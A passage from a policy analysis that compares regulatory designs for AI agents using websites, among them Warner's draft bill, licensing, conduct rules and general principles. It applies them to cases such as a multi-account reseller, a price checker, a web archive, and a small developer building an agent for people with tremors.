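The reseller passes rules that depend on permission, because each account holder has consented, the agent can come from a registered or licensed company, and every order stays within the limit of two. Warner's draft gives agents no greater rights than users have, so the shop could still enforce a limit per person, but it would first have to discover that one person controlled all 50 accounts. The conduct rule therefore describes the offence correctly, but the shop would detect it late.

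The price checker causes the least trouble. European payment law already limits licensed firms to four visits a day when the customer isn't actively asking for the information, unless the bank agrees to more. The same limit would block 1,436 of the price checker's 1,440 daily checks. Four may be too few for someone waiting for a short sale, but a shop can enforce this kind of limit without knowing why the agent is visiting.

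None of the four designs gives the archive a right to access the shop's site, because the archive has no user there whose permission it could show. Pattison and colleagues count archivists among the socially useful bots, but their principle of delegation protects only agents acting for a user. Archives therefore need a separate rule, like the legal deposit regulations that since 2013 have allowed Britain's main research libraries to copy UK websites without asking each owner. Those regulations don't extend this permission to non-profits outside that group.

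Three of the designs can leave the assistant without access. A conduct rule protects the shopper from punishment but doesn't oblige the shop to serve the assistant. Licences and registration depend on what the assistant's maker does, which the shopper can't control. The principles serve the shopper best in theory, but they would need a new law to back them, and the assistant, whose browser now looks like anyone else's, would have to identify itself.

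### Whether a small developer could comply

The two-person firm that builds an agent for people with tremors could probably afford to register under Warner's bill, at least if the FTC accepts self-attestation. In its summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) promises that startups will "compete on equal terms with the biggest tech companies". That seems optimistic, because each platform could set its own security standards. A firm whose agent worked on 20 platforms might have to meet 20 sets of standards and keep up with every change. A firm certified by an approved body would be presumed to have complied with its duties, but it might have to pay for the certification.

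Fines would be a bigger worry. The draft counts each affected user as a separate violation, and in 2025 the maximum FTC penalty was $53,088 per violation. If a fault affected all 500 of the firm's users, the theoretical maximum would be about $26.5 million. An insurer would want to know that figure, even though the FTC would be unlikely to ask for that much and the draft holds an operator responsible for a pattern of violations, not for a single mistake.

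A European-style licence would be harder to get because €50,000 in capital is a lot for two people, even before insurance and legal fees. Many small financial apps avoid this problem by connecting through a larger company that already has a licence. The tremor agent's maker could do the same, but would then depend on that company's prices and rules. The firm would pay nothing to be covered by general principles, but it would need a lawyer or a willing regulator whenever a site ignored them. Conduct rules would be the cheapest option overall, but would help least in getting the agent admitted.

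Warner's draft treats people who run an agent only for themselves as operators, so they would have to register with the FTC and take on the legal duties of an agent's provider, even though they are their own only customers. UK data protection law, by contrast, exempts individuals who handle personal data for purely household purposes. Congress could add a similar exemption to the bill. Scrapers would claim it too, so it would need a limit on requests, such as the number of pages one person could plausibly read in a day.
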